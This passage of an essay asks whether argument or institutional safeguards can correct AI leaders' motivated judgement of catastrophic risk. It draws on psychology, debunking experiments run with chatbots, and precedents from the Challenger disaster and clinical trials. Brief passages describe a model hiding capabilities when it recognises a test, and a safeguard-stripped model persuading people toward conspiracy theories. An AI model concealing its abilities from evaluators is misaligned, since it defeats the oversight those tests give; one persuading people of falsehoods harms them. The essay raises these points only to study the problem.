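# Can better argument or institutional reform correct motivated judgement about catastrophic AI risk?

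## The decisions, the people who take them, and what motivated reasoning is

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which wanting a conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence, usually without the person noticing. Psychologists have long studied it in smokers reading about cancer and coffee drinkers reading about caffeine. AI leaders, meaning the executives, founders and directors who decide what the leading AI companies build and release, are now suspected of it too. Most of them have said publicly that their technology could cause civilisation-scale harm, up to human extinction, but they also gain money, status and influence by building it. If the prospect of these gains distorts their judgement of the danger, it matters a good deal whether better argument, a better way of reaching decisions, or an outside authority with the power to stop the leaders can correct the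 distortion.

### What AI leaders have said, and what they decide

The warnings came before the companies made their fortunes. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, its current chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (*Machine intelligence, part 1*, 2015). He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. In a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, Altman and others called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Bove, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, 2023). The signatories included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Futurism.

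Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, signed too. In a 2023 interview he put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Fortune (2023) quoted him that July at "maybe 10% or 20%". On 17 September 2025, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go really well. He repeated the range of 10 to 25 percent in June 2026, in Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His view is not unusual among AI executives. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has given estimates as high as 20 percent, and Sundar Pichai of Google has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high".

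These figures do not all measure the same thing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that some people who quote a "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of disaster, mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The figures are personal guesses, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, but the people who make these guesses act on them.

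Bridge engineers generally aim for a probability of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, the online supplement to a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would kill everyone. A 10 percent risk is ten thousand times that ceiling. The public noticed the gap in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, but that inside an AI lab "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

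The comparison with bridges illustrates the puzzle but doesn't settle it, because engineers have thousands of earlier bridges to learn from and a bridge offers much smaller benefits than advanced AI might. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might save us from it. Many people find that limit shockingly high, yet it is a fifth of the low end of Amodei's range. The mathematician Olle Häggström discusses Aaronson's figure at length in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He doesn't disclose his own limit, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages.

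AI leaders decide whether to train a more capable model, whether to release or delay it, and how much to disclose about what it can do. Häggström discusses OpenAI's release of GPT-5, which was still pending when he wrote in August 2025. He compares Altman to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. He adds that the driver, unlike Altman, asks the passengers. He also recalls OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI had concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources on its own, and released it while calling for further research on this. Amodei withheld the model Mythos from the public because of the cyberattacks it might enable, and told Bloomberg that this had hurt Anthropic commercially.

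These choices are harder than a single yes or no. A company must run a model internally before it can test it, so the decision to train already carries some of the risk. The decisions also recur, and Häggström warns against treating a tolerable level of risk as an allowance for each new model. At a 2 percent risk per release, the chance of getting through 35 releases unharmed is 0.98 to the power of 35, slightly less than one half. Very few people make these choices, and Amodei himself has objected to that, as Rogelberg reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2025), and has asked for heavier regulation.

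### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

Most later research on motivated reasoning starts from the distinction between accuracy goals and directional goals that the psychologist Ziva Kunda drew in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). People with an accuracy goal want the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular one. Both goals influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use. Those with an accuracy goal favour the ones that seem most appropriate to the problem, and those with a directional goal favour the ones most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

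Kunda suggested how this might happen without conscious cheating. Someone who wants a conclusion to be true starts by asking whether it is. People tend to test a hypothesis by looking for cases that fit it, so the search favours the conclusion they want. The person recalls supporting evidence, builds a case that seems likely to persuade a dispassionate observer, and accepts it, without noticing that a different wish would have brought different evidence to mind. An experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues is consistent with this account. People who judged research on capital punishment were harsher on studies that contradicted their views, and telling them to be objective did not reduce the bias. The bias disappeared when the experimenters asked them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

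In Kunda's account, people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". If they cannot build a justification, they give up the conclusion they wanted. In an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, people whom the experimenters had induced to describe a dull task as exciting and fun came to rate it more favourably, but only at 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5. Vague questions leave more room for wishful belief than precise ones. People rate themselves above average more readily on ambiguous traits than on clear ones, and the tendency shrinks when a researcher supplies a specific definition. The probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, with no past cases to check against, should therefore leave a great deal of room. That is an inference from Kunda's account, and Kunda did not study executives.

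One of Kunda's experiments bears on the objection that AI leaders have every reason to judge the danger correctly because they would die in the catastrophe too. Men and women read an article that linked caffeine to health risks for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risks as serious. The women who doubted the article were the ones a false sense of safety would hurt, but this personal stake in the truth did not protect them. Kunda warned that people who play down early symptoms of skin cancer may die as a result.

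Motivated reasoning can look like lying, ignorance or ordinary error. Unlike a liar, a motivated reasoner believes the false statement and would repeat it in private. Motivated reasoners often have the evidence that an ignorant person lacks, but they fail to recall it or discount it. Ordinary error is the hardest to distinguish from motivated reasoning, because both can produce the same false belief, held with the same sincerity. An ordinary error, however, would persist even if the person wanted something different.

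Psychologists argued for years over whether their experiments could detect that difference. For instance, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did, perhaps because they wished it false, or perhaps because they had always thought smoking fairly safe, which would also explain why they smoked. The caffeine experiment was an attempt to separate the two explanations, since men presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine as women but had nothing to fear from the article. No one can run that comparison on AI leaders. People who already think the risk manageable are more likely to found AI companies, so a founder's low estimate may have nothing to do with the company's share price. Kunda described the case for the proposed mechanism as "by no means ironclad", although she thought it clear that directional goals do affect reasoning.

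### Four sources of a bad decision

Suppose an AI leader releases a model that should have been withheld. Motivated reasoning is one of four possible explanations, and each requires a different remedy.

The leader may have lacked information. Häggström thinks it untenable that the heads of the leading companies are unaware of the risk, given how often they have talked about it. But they could know that the risk exists without knowing how large it is. Tests cannot cover every situation a model will meet in use, and a model able to recognise a test might hide what it can do. A leader who interprets the results fairly could therefore still be badly wrong, and would need better measurement to correct the error.

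Alternatively, the leader had the information but was biased in weighing it. Kunda and a colleague, B. R. Sherman, found this bias in how people read medical research. Readers threatened by a study listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated those methods as less sound, although they still recognised that some parts were stronger than others. An AI leader in the same position would read an alarming test result closely and find flaws in it, perhaps all of them real, but would not look as hard for flaws in a reassuring one.

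A third possibility is that the leader sees the risk accurately but goes ahead because the gains are private while the harm falls on everyone, or because of race pressure, the incentive to proceed when a competitor is expected to proceed anyway. The If Anyone Builds It supplement describes an engineer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, believes that resigning would hardly change the odds, and collects a six- or seven-figure salary. Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation is overstated as an account of most people in the industry. How far it holds is disputed, but where it does, explaining the size of the risk gives the engineer no new information.

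Finally, the leader may honestly disagree with the critics. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who founded the company AMI Labs, regards any figure as a wild guess and thinks the danger is much smaller than that of nuclear war. Both can read the same published research, but the evidence is so thin that careful people with different assumptions about how intelligent machines behave can reach very different conclusions. One of the two men must be wrong, possibly disastrously, but he need not be biased. The fact that a leader's estimate is lower than one's own is therefore not enough to show that the leader's judgement is distorted.

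The four can also occur together. A leader under race pressure has a motive to find the risk tolerable, and poor tests make it easier to reach that conclusion.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows why it matters which of these is at work. The numbers are illustrative and estimate nothing about any real company. A leader gains 1 if the company builds a powerful system and all goes well, and loses 4 in a catastrophe. If nobody builds it, the leader gets 0. Write p for the probability of catastrophe. The expected value of proceeding is then

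(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p,

which is positive only when p is below 0.2.

Suppose that the evidence supports a risk of 0.3 but the leader, through motivated reasoning, believes it is 0.1. The leader proceeds because the expected value of doing so appears to be 0.5, when it is actually −0.5. A correct estimate would have stopped this leader, so any argument, procedure or outside reviewer that produced one would have prevented the mistake.

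The threshold of 0.2 comes from how heavily the leader weighs the loss. If the leader counted a catastrophe as 49 times as bad as success is good, the threshold would fall to 0.02, or 2 percent, which is Aaronson's limit. The loss would have to count almost 100,000 times as much as the gain to bring the threshold down to the bridge engineers' 1 in 100,000. Two people can therefore agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about whether to take it.

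The calculation changes if competitors will build the system whatever this leader does. If they build it alone, the risk of catastrophe is 0.30. The leader's company is a little more careful than its rivals, so joining them lowers the risk to 0.28. Proceeding is then worth 1 − 5 × 0.28, or −0.40. Abstaining is now worth −4 × 0.30, or −1.20, instead of 0, because the leader forgoes the gain and still suffers any catastrophe the others cause. Both options are bad, but proceeding is clearly less bad.

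This leader already has the risk right, so correcting the estimate changes nothing. Even if joining left the risk unchanged, no estimate short of certain doom would change the decision. At any risk level p, proceeding would then beat abstaining by 1 − p, which is the private gain multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it. The leader would still join if doing so raised the risk, up to 0.44. A person who cared only about preventing the catastrophe would join at 0.28 and refuse at anything above 0.30. Between 0.30 and 0.44, the private gain alone drives the leader's decision, but an observer would hear both people give the same reason for joining.

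The decision here depends most on whether the leader believes others will build the system anyway. Suppose building alone carries a risk of 30 percent. Then proceeding is the better choice only if the probability that rivals go ahead exceeds about 38 percent. Of two leaders who agree about the danger, one who puts that probability at 90 percent will build, and one who puts it at 20 percent will hold back.

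Real AI leaders reason in much this way. Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic's actions lower the chance of catastrophe more than they raise it, which is the step from 0.30 to 0.28. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. Both positions may be sound. But a forecast of what rivals will do, and of how much safer one's own company is than theirs, is at least as hard to check as the probability of catastrophe, and just as convenient for someone who wants to build. Motivated reasoning can distort these forecasts without changing the risk estimate. A leader could sincerely announce a 25 percent chance of disaster and still be wrong about the forecasts that determine whether building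 is justified.

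## The view that better argument can correct the error

If motivated reasoning does distort AI leaders' forecasts, the simplest remedy is to show them where their reasoning goes wrong. A number of psychologists and political scientists think people will revise even beliefs they are attached to when someone answers their particular reasons for holding them. They reject the pessimistic view that people with a motive to reject a fact will find a way to do so, and think argument has a bad reputation largely because of arguments too general to address those reasons. None of them experimented on AI executives, so applying their findings to AI companies is an extrapolation.

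### Why people reason better against an opponent

The theory behind this view comes from *Why do humans reason?* (2011), in which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved to produce arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate other people's arguments. They wanted to explain why reasoning is poor at helping individuals find the truth. People fail simple logic problems in the laboratory, and when they think a question over they mostly collect support for what they already believed.

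Their case starts from the claim that communication lasts only if both speakers and listeners gain from it. Listeners can be misled, so they check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already believe. These checks keep out falsehoods, but also true and useful messages from people the listener has no special reason to trust. A speaker without that trust can offer an argument, starting from premises the listener already accepts and showing that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. The listener can then judge whether the conclusion follows, without taking the speaker's word for it.

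On this account, people should reason differently as speakers and as listeners. A speaker wants to win, so they look for reasons that support their own side. They can also be lazy and offer the first passable reason, since the listener will object if it is weak. Listeners have to be more demanding, because accepting a bad argument harms them, but they also lose something if they reject a good one. When two people who disagree argue it out, each makes the case for one side and tests the other's. Someone who reasons alone has no one to test their case, and tends to end up with more reasons for their original hunch. By this theory, a founder who thinks hard about catastrophic risk in private, or among colleagues who joined because they agreed, is badly placed to notice a mistake, and more hours of thinking may not help.

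Evans (2011) questioned the evolutionary account in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepting that reasoning may have begun as argumentation but holding that it later came to serve reflection and decision-making as well. This objection does not undermine the practical claim that argument can correct error, which requires only that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Replying to critics, Mercier and Sperber (2019) added that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. If so, the general pessimism about argument is weak evidence against its effectiveness.

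Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning gives this view considerable support. If people can believe what they want only when they can find a seemingly reasonable justification, then refuting the justification should remove the belief. The believer may find another justification, which the opponent must also answer, so a tailored exchange over several rounds should work better than a leaflet.

### Talking believers out of conspiracy theories

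Conspiracy theories are a hard test of the view that better argument can correct motivated judgement. Psychologists have often explained belief in them by a need for control, certainty or a sense of being special, and if that is right, believers should dismiss contrary evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a single statement, which the participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each participant then had a three-round conversation with the model. The researchers randomly assigned whether the model was instructed to talk them out of the belief, starting from the evidence they had given, or to discuss a neutral topic.

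The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. After the conversations in the first experiment, 27.4 percent of treated participants had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. The researchers found no significant decay in the effect when they followed up with the first experiment's participants ten days and two months later.

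Those figures come from the original paper, which has since needed correcting. *Science* warned readers about it after the researchers reported that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). The primary analyses in the corrected release of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the paper. The average fall of about 20 percent and its persistence at two months still stand. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

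One of the exchanges shows how the model could accept a fact that believers cited while explaining why it didn't support their conclusion. Many people who think the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 point out that burning jet fuel cannot melt steel. The researchers describe the model's answer in an essay translated into Slovenian as *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*. The model agreed that jet fuel cannot melt steel, but cited the American Institute of Steel Construction as saying that the fuel burns hot enough to make steel lose more than half its strength, which is more than enough to bring down a tower.

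*Just the facts* (2025), by the same team, tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to find out what made it work. The conversation worked when the model stated that its aim was to change the person's mind, and also when the model supplied facts without trying to persuade. It failed only when the model tried to persuade without giving counterevidence.

The effect is smaller in harder cases. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, suspected that the 2024 participants had picked topics of little personal importance, since the most popular was the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They ran a similar test on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and belief fell by 7.9 points relative to a control group. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*,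 intervened within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk, when investigators had published little. Belief in the participants' own theories fell by about 7 points in each case, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than among people who read a fact sheet. On the Trump shooting, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more on arguing that people should be slow to draw conclusions. It is unclear whether the conversation made people more sceptical about later events, because the two follow-ups had different results.

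AI dialogues also changed beliefs tied to group identity. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand described an experiment by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues on 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The dialogue substantially reduced their belief in it, and participants who began with unfavourable views of Jews became more favourable.

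These changes of mind are real but mostly partial. The psychologist Robbie Sutton made this point to Science News about the 2024 experiments, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. Most participants still believed the theory afterwards, and Sutton thinks the longings that drew them to it had not changed.

A more serious difficulty is that the same method can strengthen false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue either for it or against it. In the first of their four experiments, which used a model stripped of its safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. People also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger.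 When the researchers told a model to use only accurate claims, arguing against the theory still lowered belief by 11 points, but arguing for it raised belief by only 4.6. People are therefore open to argument, as this view requires, but bad arguments can persuade them too, and an exchange favours the truth when both sides have to keep to the facts.

### Making the evidence harder to misread

Argument can also fail because the evidence takes effort to understand, which leaves room for people to read it the way they want. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested this on non-Muslim adults in Britain. Some participants read a table of invented data about German towns. Of 242 towns that had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms, support for Islamic extremism had risen in 181 and fallen in 61. Of 104 towns that had kept their rules, it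 had risen in 87 and fallen in 17. Support therefore rose less often in the towns that relaxed their rules (75 percent) than in those that didn't (84 percent), though a reader who notices only the figure of 181 may conclude that prayer rooms increase extremism. Other participants saw a version in which the correct answer was an increase, and others saw similar tables about a skin cream.

Participants worked on the same table twice, with help the second time. In the first experiment, the help was a written explanation of the calculation and the resulting percentages. Correct answers rose from 53 to 63 percent, but participants still tended to find the answer that suited their politics, and the researchers detected no significant drop in that bias. In the second experiment, the researchers printed the percentages in the table itself, beside the raw numbers. The clearest change was among people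 who scored high on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures deference to authority and attachment to tradition. Before the help, 64 percent of them answered correctly when the answer suited their politics and 31 percent when it did not. Afterwards, the figures were 64 and 62 percent. Among low scorers, the gap shrank less, from 19 points to 13.

Both groups had the percentages the second time, but the first group had to read a paragraph to find them, and many apparently did not. The result is only suggestive, because the prayer-room comparison in the second experiment included just 171 people, divided among four conditions. No group saw the table twice without help, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Gustafsson and colleagues also acknowledge that the task cannot separate a wish for one answer from a prior expectation of it.

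An earlier experiment by Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues comes closer to AI forecasts. Participants read that a law allowing people to carry concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of gun rights tended to think the high end was more likely, while people less keen on guns tended to favour the low end. A simple graph showing that the middle values were the most probable substantially reduced the difference. A forecast of a "10 to 25 percent" chance of catastrophe gives readers, and perhaps its author, similar room to favour the end that suits them. No one can draw such a graph for AI catastrophe with any authority, but a company can at least report the percentage of tests in which a model did something dangerous, next to the level at which it had promised to stop.

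### Opposed groups and the same evidence

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2022) found that partisans on either side changed their views in the same direction and by roughly the same amount when they received the same information. The book draws on 23 randomised experiments, according to the research network EGAP's profile of him. The finding counts against the common worry that argument backfires and leaves opponents more entrenched. The publisher's summary calls backfire "rare to nonexistent" and says that people usually move "at least a little bit". This is compatible with the capital punishment experiment that Kunda discussed, since a reader can find flaws in an unwelcome study and still move slightly towards it.

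An advocate of argument can settle for much less than agreement, because evidence that moves two people in the same direction can change a decision without bringing them closer together. If an AI leader puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent and a critic puts it at 50 percent, a test might then produce a result that is three times as likely if the technology is headed for catastrophe as if it is not. By the rules of probability, each of them should multiply the odds of catastrophe by three. The leader's odds go from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25 percent. The critic's go from 1 to 1 up to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The gap between them has grown from 40 points to 50, but the leader should now stop, because in the simplest version of the worked example above, proceeding was worthwhile only below 20 percent.

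### The conditions under which argument works

For argument to correct an error, the parties have to be answering the same question. In the dialogue experiments, participants rated one written statement before and after a conversation with a model, which addressed the reasons they had given for it. Disputes about AI risk often lack a shared question, partly because people use "doom" to mean different things. A leader and a critic would first have to agree on a narrower question, such as whether a certain model can carry out a cyberattack unaided.

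They also need evidence that both can check. The model in *Just the facts* had no effect without counterevidence, and an AI arguing for conspiracy theories was about two-thirds less persuasive when it had to be accurate. After the two shootings, when evidence was scarce, the dialogues still worked, but the effect was roughly half that of the 2024 experiments. In how much evidence is available, the probability of an AI catastrophe is closer to those shootings than to the Kennedy assassination.

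Trust in the source matters, though how much depends on the setting. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Before the conversation, some read a warning that the model was biased against their party. The strongest warning reduced the correction by 28 percent, and those who read it wrote longer and more combative replies. The evidence conflicts on whether the messenger's identity matters. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no difference in effect among 955 people whether their partner was labelled an AI or an expert. In Ballot and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, however, the conversation worked nearly twice as well when people thought they were talking to a human, apparently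 because they saw that partner as more neutral. An AI executive may well respond to a rival, or to a campaigner who wants the company shut down, as those partisans responded to a chatbot they had been warned about.

Finally, people must have little to lose by changing their minds. Participants in these studies could concede a point in private and lose nothing. The researchers did not vary what participants stood to lose, so we can only guess how much the results depend on it. The nearest evidence is in the 2024 paper, where the effect shrank to about 6 points, but did not disappear, among people who called the conspiracy theory extremely important to their view of the world. AI leaders have more at stake than their view of the world, so their situation differs even from that group's.

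### The objection that AI leaders have already heard the arguments

In Costello and colleagues' interpretation, most conspiracy believers are reasonable people who are misinformed and have never met a good rebuttal. That description does not seem to fit AI leaders, who have given many of the warnings themselves and employ researchers to study the danger. If the arguments were going to change what these leaders do, they probably would have done so by now. The leaders also have a large financial incentive to conclude that the arguments are weak, and the resources to find objections that a survey participant would never think of.

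Defenders of argument can reply that hearing a case is different from having to answer one. The 2023 statement on extinction risk contained no argument. Interviewers usually get an estimate of the risk but seldom press repeatedly for the evidence behind it. Public debates about AI risk tend to range over the whole subject. As far as the public record shows, few leaders have debated an informed critic at length on one specific claim that both sides could check.

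Some of the claims leaders rely on can be tested. For example, researchers can train a model to conceal a dangerous ability and see whether a company's tests find it. If the tests miss it, a leader who had found them reassuring would have to give up that evidence, even if their overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe hardly changed. The forecast that rivals will go ahead regardless is harder to check, but a critic can still ask which rivals, how soon, and what the leader would accept as a sign that those rivals were willing to stop.

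This reply is reasonable, but it is a prediction about an exchange that has hardly been tried. It also covers only leaders whose judgement of the facts is distorted, not those who see the risk accurately and proceed for private gain. Leaders would also have to agree to take part. Even with ordinary members of the public, the difficulty is getting people to talk to the chatbot, as New Atlas reported in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. The participants in these experiments had signed up for a study, whereas a chief executive can refuse, and has more reason to refuse if they have a lot to lose from the conversation.

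## The view that procedures and institutions must do the correcting

A chief executive can more easily refuse to debate a critic than ignore an existing law or board rule. People who expect little from argument can therefore try to change how companies make decisions rather than what their leaders believe. Other fields routinely take this approach. For example, drug researchers may hope that their drug works, but journals and regulators make them state what will count as success before anyone has seen the results.

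### Why self-correction is unreliable

In *Bad Beliefs*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2022) argues that most people who reject what experts accept about climate science, evolution or vaccines reason much as everyone else does, contrary to the usual explanations that they lack information or reason badly. Nearly all knowledge of complicated subjects comes from trusting other people, so someone who trusts the wrong people can reason sensibly and still reach a false conclusion, just as a traveller can get lost by following a tourist office map that pranksters have altered.

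Levy calls what other people believe and do "higher-order evidence", meaning evidence about how good the rest of the evidence is and how well people have responded to it. Experts rely on it too. In a study that Levy discusses, 54 percent of lung specialists ordered a CT scan for a patient whose symptoms the researchers described. When the researchers added that someone had already ordered the scan, 71 percent let it go ahead. The researchers considered this a bias because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision on a close question is real evidence, and that the specialists were right to give it weight.

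AI leaders receive plenty of higher-order evidence that the risk is tolerable. Their colleagues chose to join them, investors have given them money, and rival companies are building the same thing. Most of these people gain if the work continues, so their behaviour is a poor guide to the danger. A leader could still respond to it reasonably and end up overconfident. If Levy is right, urging leaders to think harder will help less than changing whose opinions reach them and how much those opinions count.

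Applying Levy's argument to AI risk stretches it beyond the cases he wrote about. He doubts that motivated reasoning explains most of the beliefs he discusses. His advice to defer to experts works for climate change because climate scientists agree, but experts on AI risk disagree. His case for repairing institutions is still useful because it holds whether a leader is biased or misled.

The philosopher Quassim Cassam, in *Intellectual Vice and Self-awareness*, gives a reason to distrust self-examination. Some faults of thinking, which he calls stealthy vices, prevent people from noticing that they have them. Careless thinkers can see their mistakes piling up and conclude that they are careless, but closed-minded thinkers would need an open mind to discover their fault. Cassam imagines Oliver, who opposes immigration, and Olivia, who attributes his view to prejudice. Oliver cannot accept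 her diagnosis without undermining his belief, so he is more likely to accuse her of wishful thinking.

Wishful thinking can hide itself in much the same way. In *Vices of the Mind, by Quassim Cassam*, a review of Cassam's 2019 book, Alessandra Tanesini argues that people cannot keep a belief while thinking that they hold it for disreputable motives, so they explain the motives away. Suppose an AI leader sincerely asks whether owning shares has affected their estimate of the risk. The leader will review the reasons for the estimate, find them convincing, and conclude that the shares did not affect it. Accusing the leader of bias might even make things worse. Tanesini cites evidence from the philosopher Mark Alfano that people behave more viciously when others call them vicious.

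According to *Exploring Epistemic Vices* (Beatson, Joly Chock et al., 2019), Cassam argues in his book that people can sometimes reduce a bias if they are aware of it, want to change and make the effort. When they can't, he recommends outsmarting the bias, which means limiting its harm without removing it. Levy thinks Cassam expects far too much of individual virtue, but both philosophers would look for outside help with a bias that people cannot see in themselves.

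### Four mechanisms

Organisations can guard against a bias by committing themselves before the temptation arises. A researcher testing a useless heart drug might measure twenty things, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. By the usual statistical standard, each has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40 percent. A researcher who chooses the headline measure after seeing the results can therefore report success that often, perhaps while sincerely believing that this measure was always the important one. Naming a single measure in advance keeps the chance at 2.5 percent. An AI company can similarly write down which test result would stop a release, and do so before anyone runs the test and before customers are waiting for the model.

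Institutions can also separate the person who gains from the person who judges. Four estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which the physicist Richard Feynman wrote for the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, suggest why this matters. Managers at NASA, the US space agency, put the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers put it at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, which was at least a thousand times the managers' figure. Four estimates are too few to prove that self-interest caused the differences, but the lowest figures came from the people with most to gain from a reliable engine.

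A judge also needs a starting point other than the interested party's reasoning, such as an outside standard or a base rate, which is how often similar things have gone wrong before. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had studied the record of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's two boosters. Out of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable even with special care. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be close to 1.

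The remaining mechanism is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. Before Challenger's last flight NASA did the opposite, requiring a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) recounts. The burden matters most when evidence is thin. Suppose everyone agrees that a model with more than a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster should not be released, but the evidence fits anything from 1 to 30 percent. Neither the critics nor the company can prove which side of 5 percent the risk is on. Without any change in anyone's estimate, the company releases the model if the critics have to prove danger, and withholds it if the company has to prove safety.

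### Anaesthesia

Deaths attributable to anaesthesia fell from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 13,000 over fifty years, according to *Pediatric Anesthesia Specialty Societies and Multi-Institutional Collaborations*. The monitoring standards that the profession introduced in the 1980s may explain part of the fall. They made watching the patient a routine requirement, so this depended less on how confident the anaesthetist felt.

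The anaesthetists had a financial reason to accept the guidelines that Harvard's hospitals drew up in 1983. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* traces the guidelines to discussions about the high cost of malpractice insurance. Jeffrey Cooper's safety research in the late 1970s added to the pressure, as did a 1982 television documentary which warned that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage. Accidents were already costing anaesthetists money, so their private interest was closer to their patients' interest than an AI company's is to the public's.

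Showing that monitoring caused the improvement is harder. The best-studied device is the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to measure the oxygen in the blood. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of randomised trials in which oximeters reduced episodes of low blood oxygen by 33 to 67 percent but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. None of the trials was large enough to detect an effect on deaths. Even at the old death rate of 1 in 2,500, a trial would need roughly 118,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate.

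Comparing deaths before and after the standards does not settle the matter either, because much else changed over the same years. *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery* lists better drugs, cleaner operating conditions and better care after surgery among the possible causes of the fall in deaths. The two death rates are fifty years apart, so they also do not show whether deaths fell gradually or dropped suddenly after the standards were in place. The device detects a dangerous condition that doctors can treat, so the standards probably saved lives, but nobody can say how many.

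### Clinical trials

Trial registration is a purer test of commitment in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure meant to decide whether a treatment works. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8 percent) did. One trial in each period found harm, and the rest found no clear effect. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, on the public database ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing.

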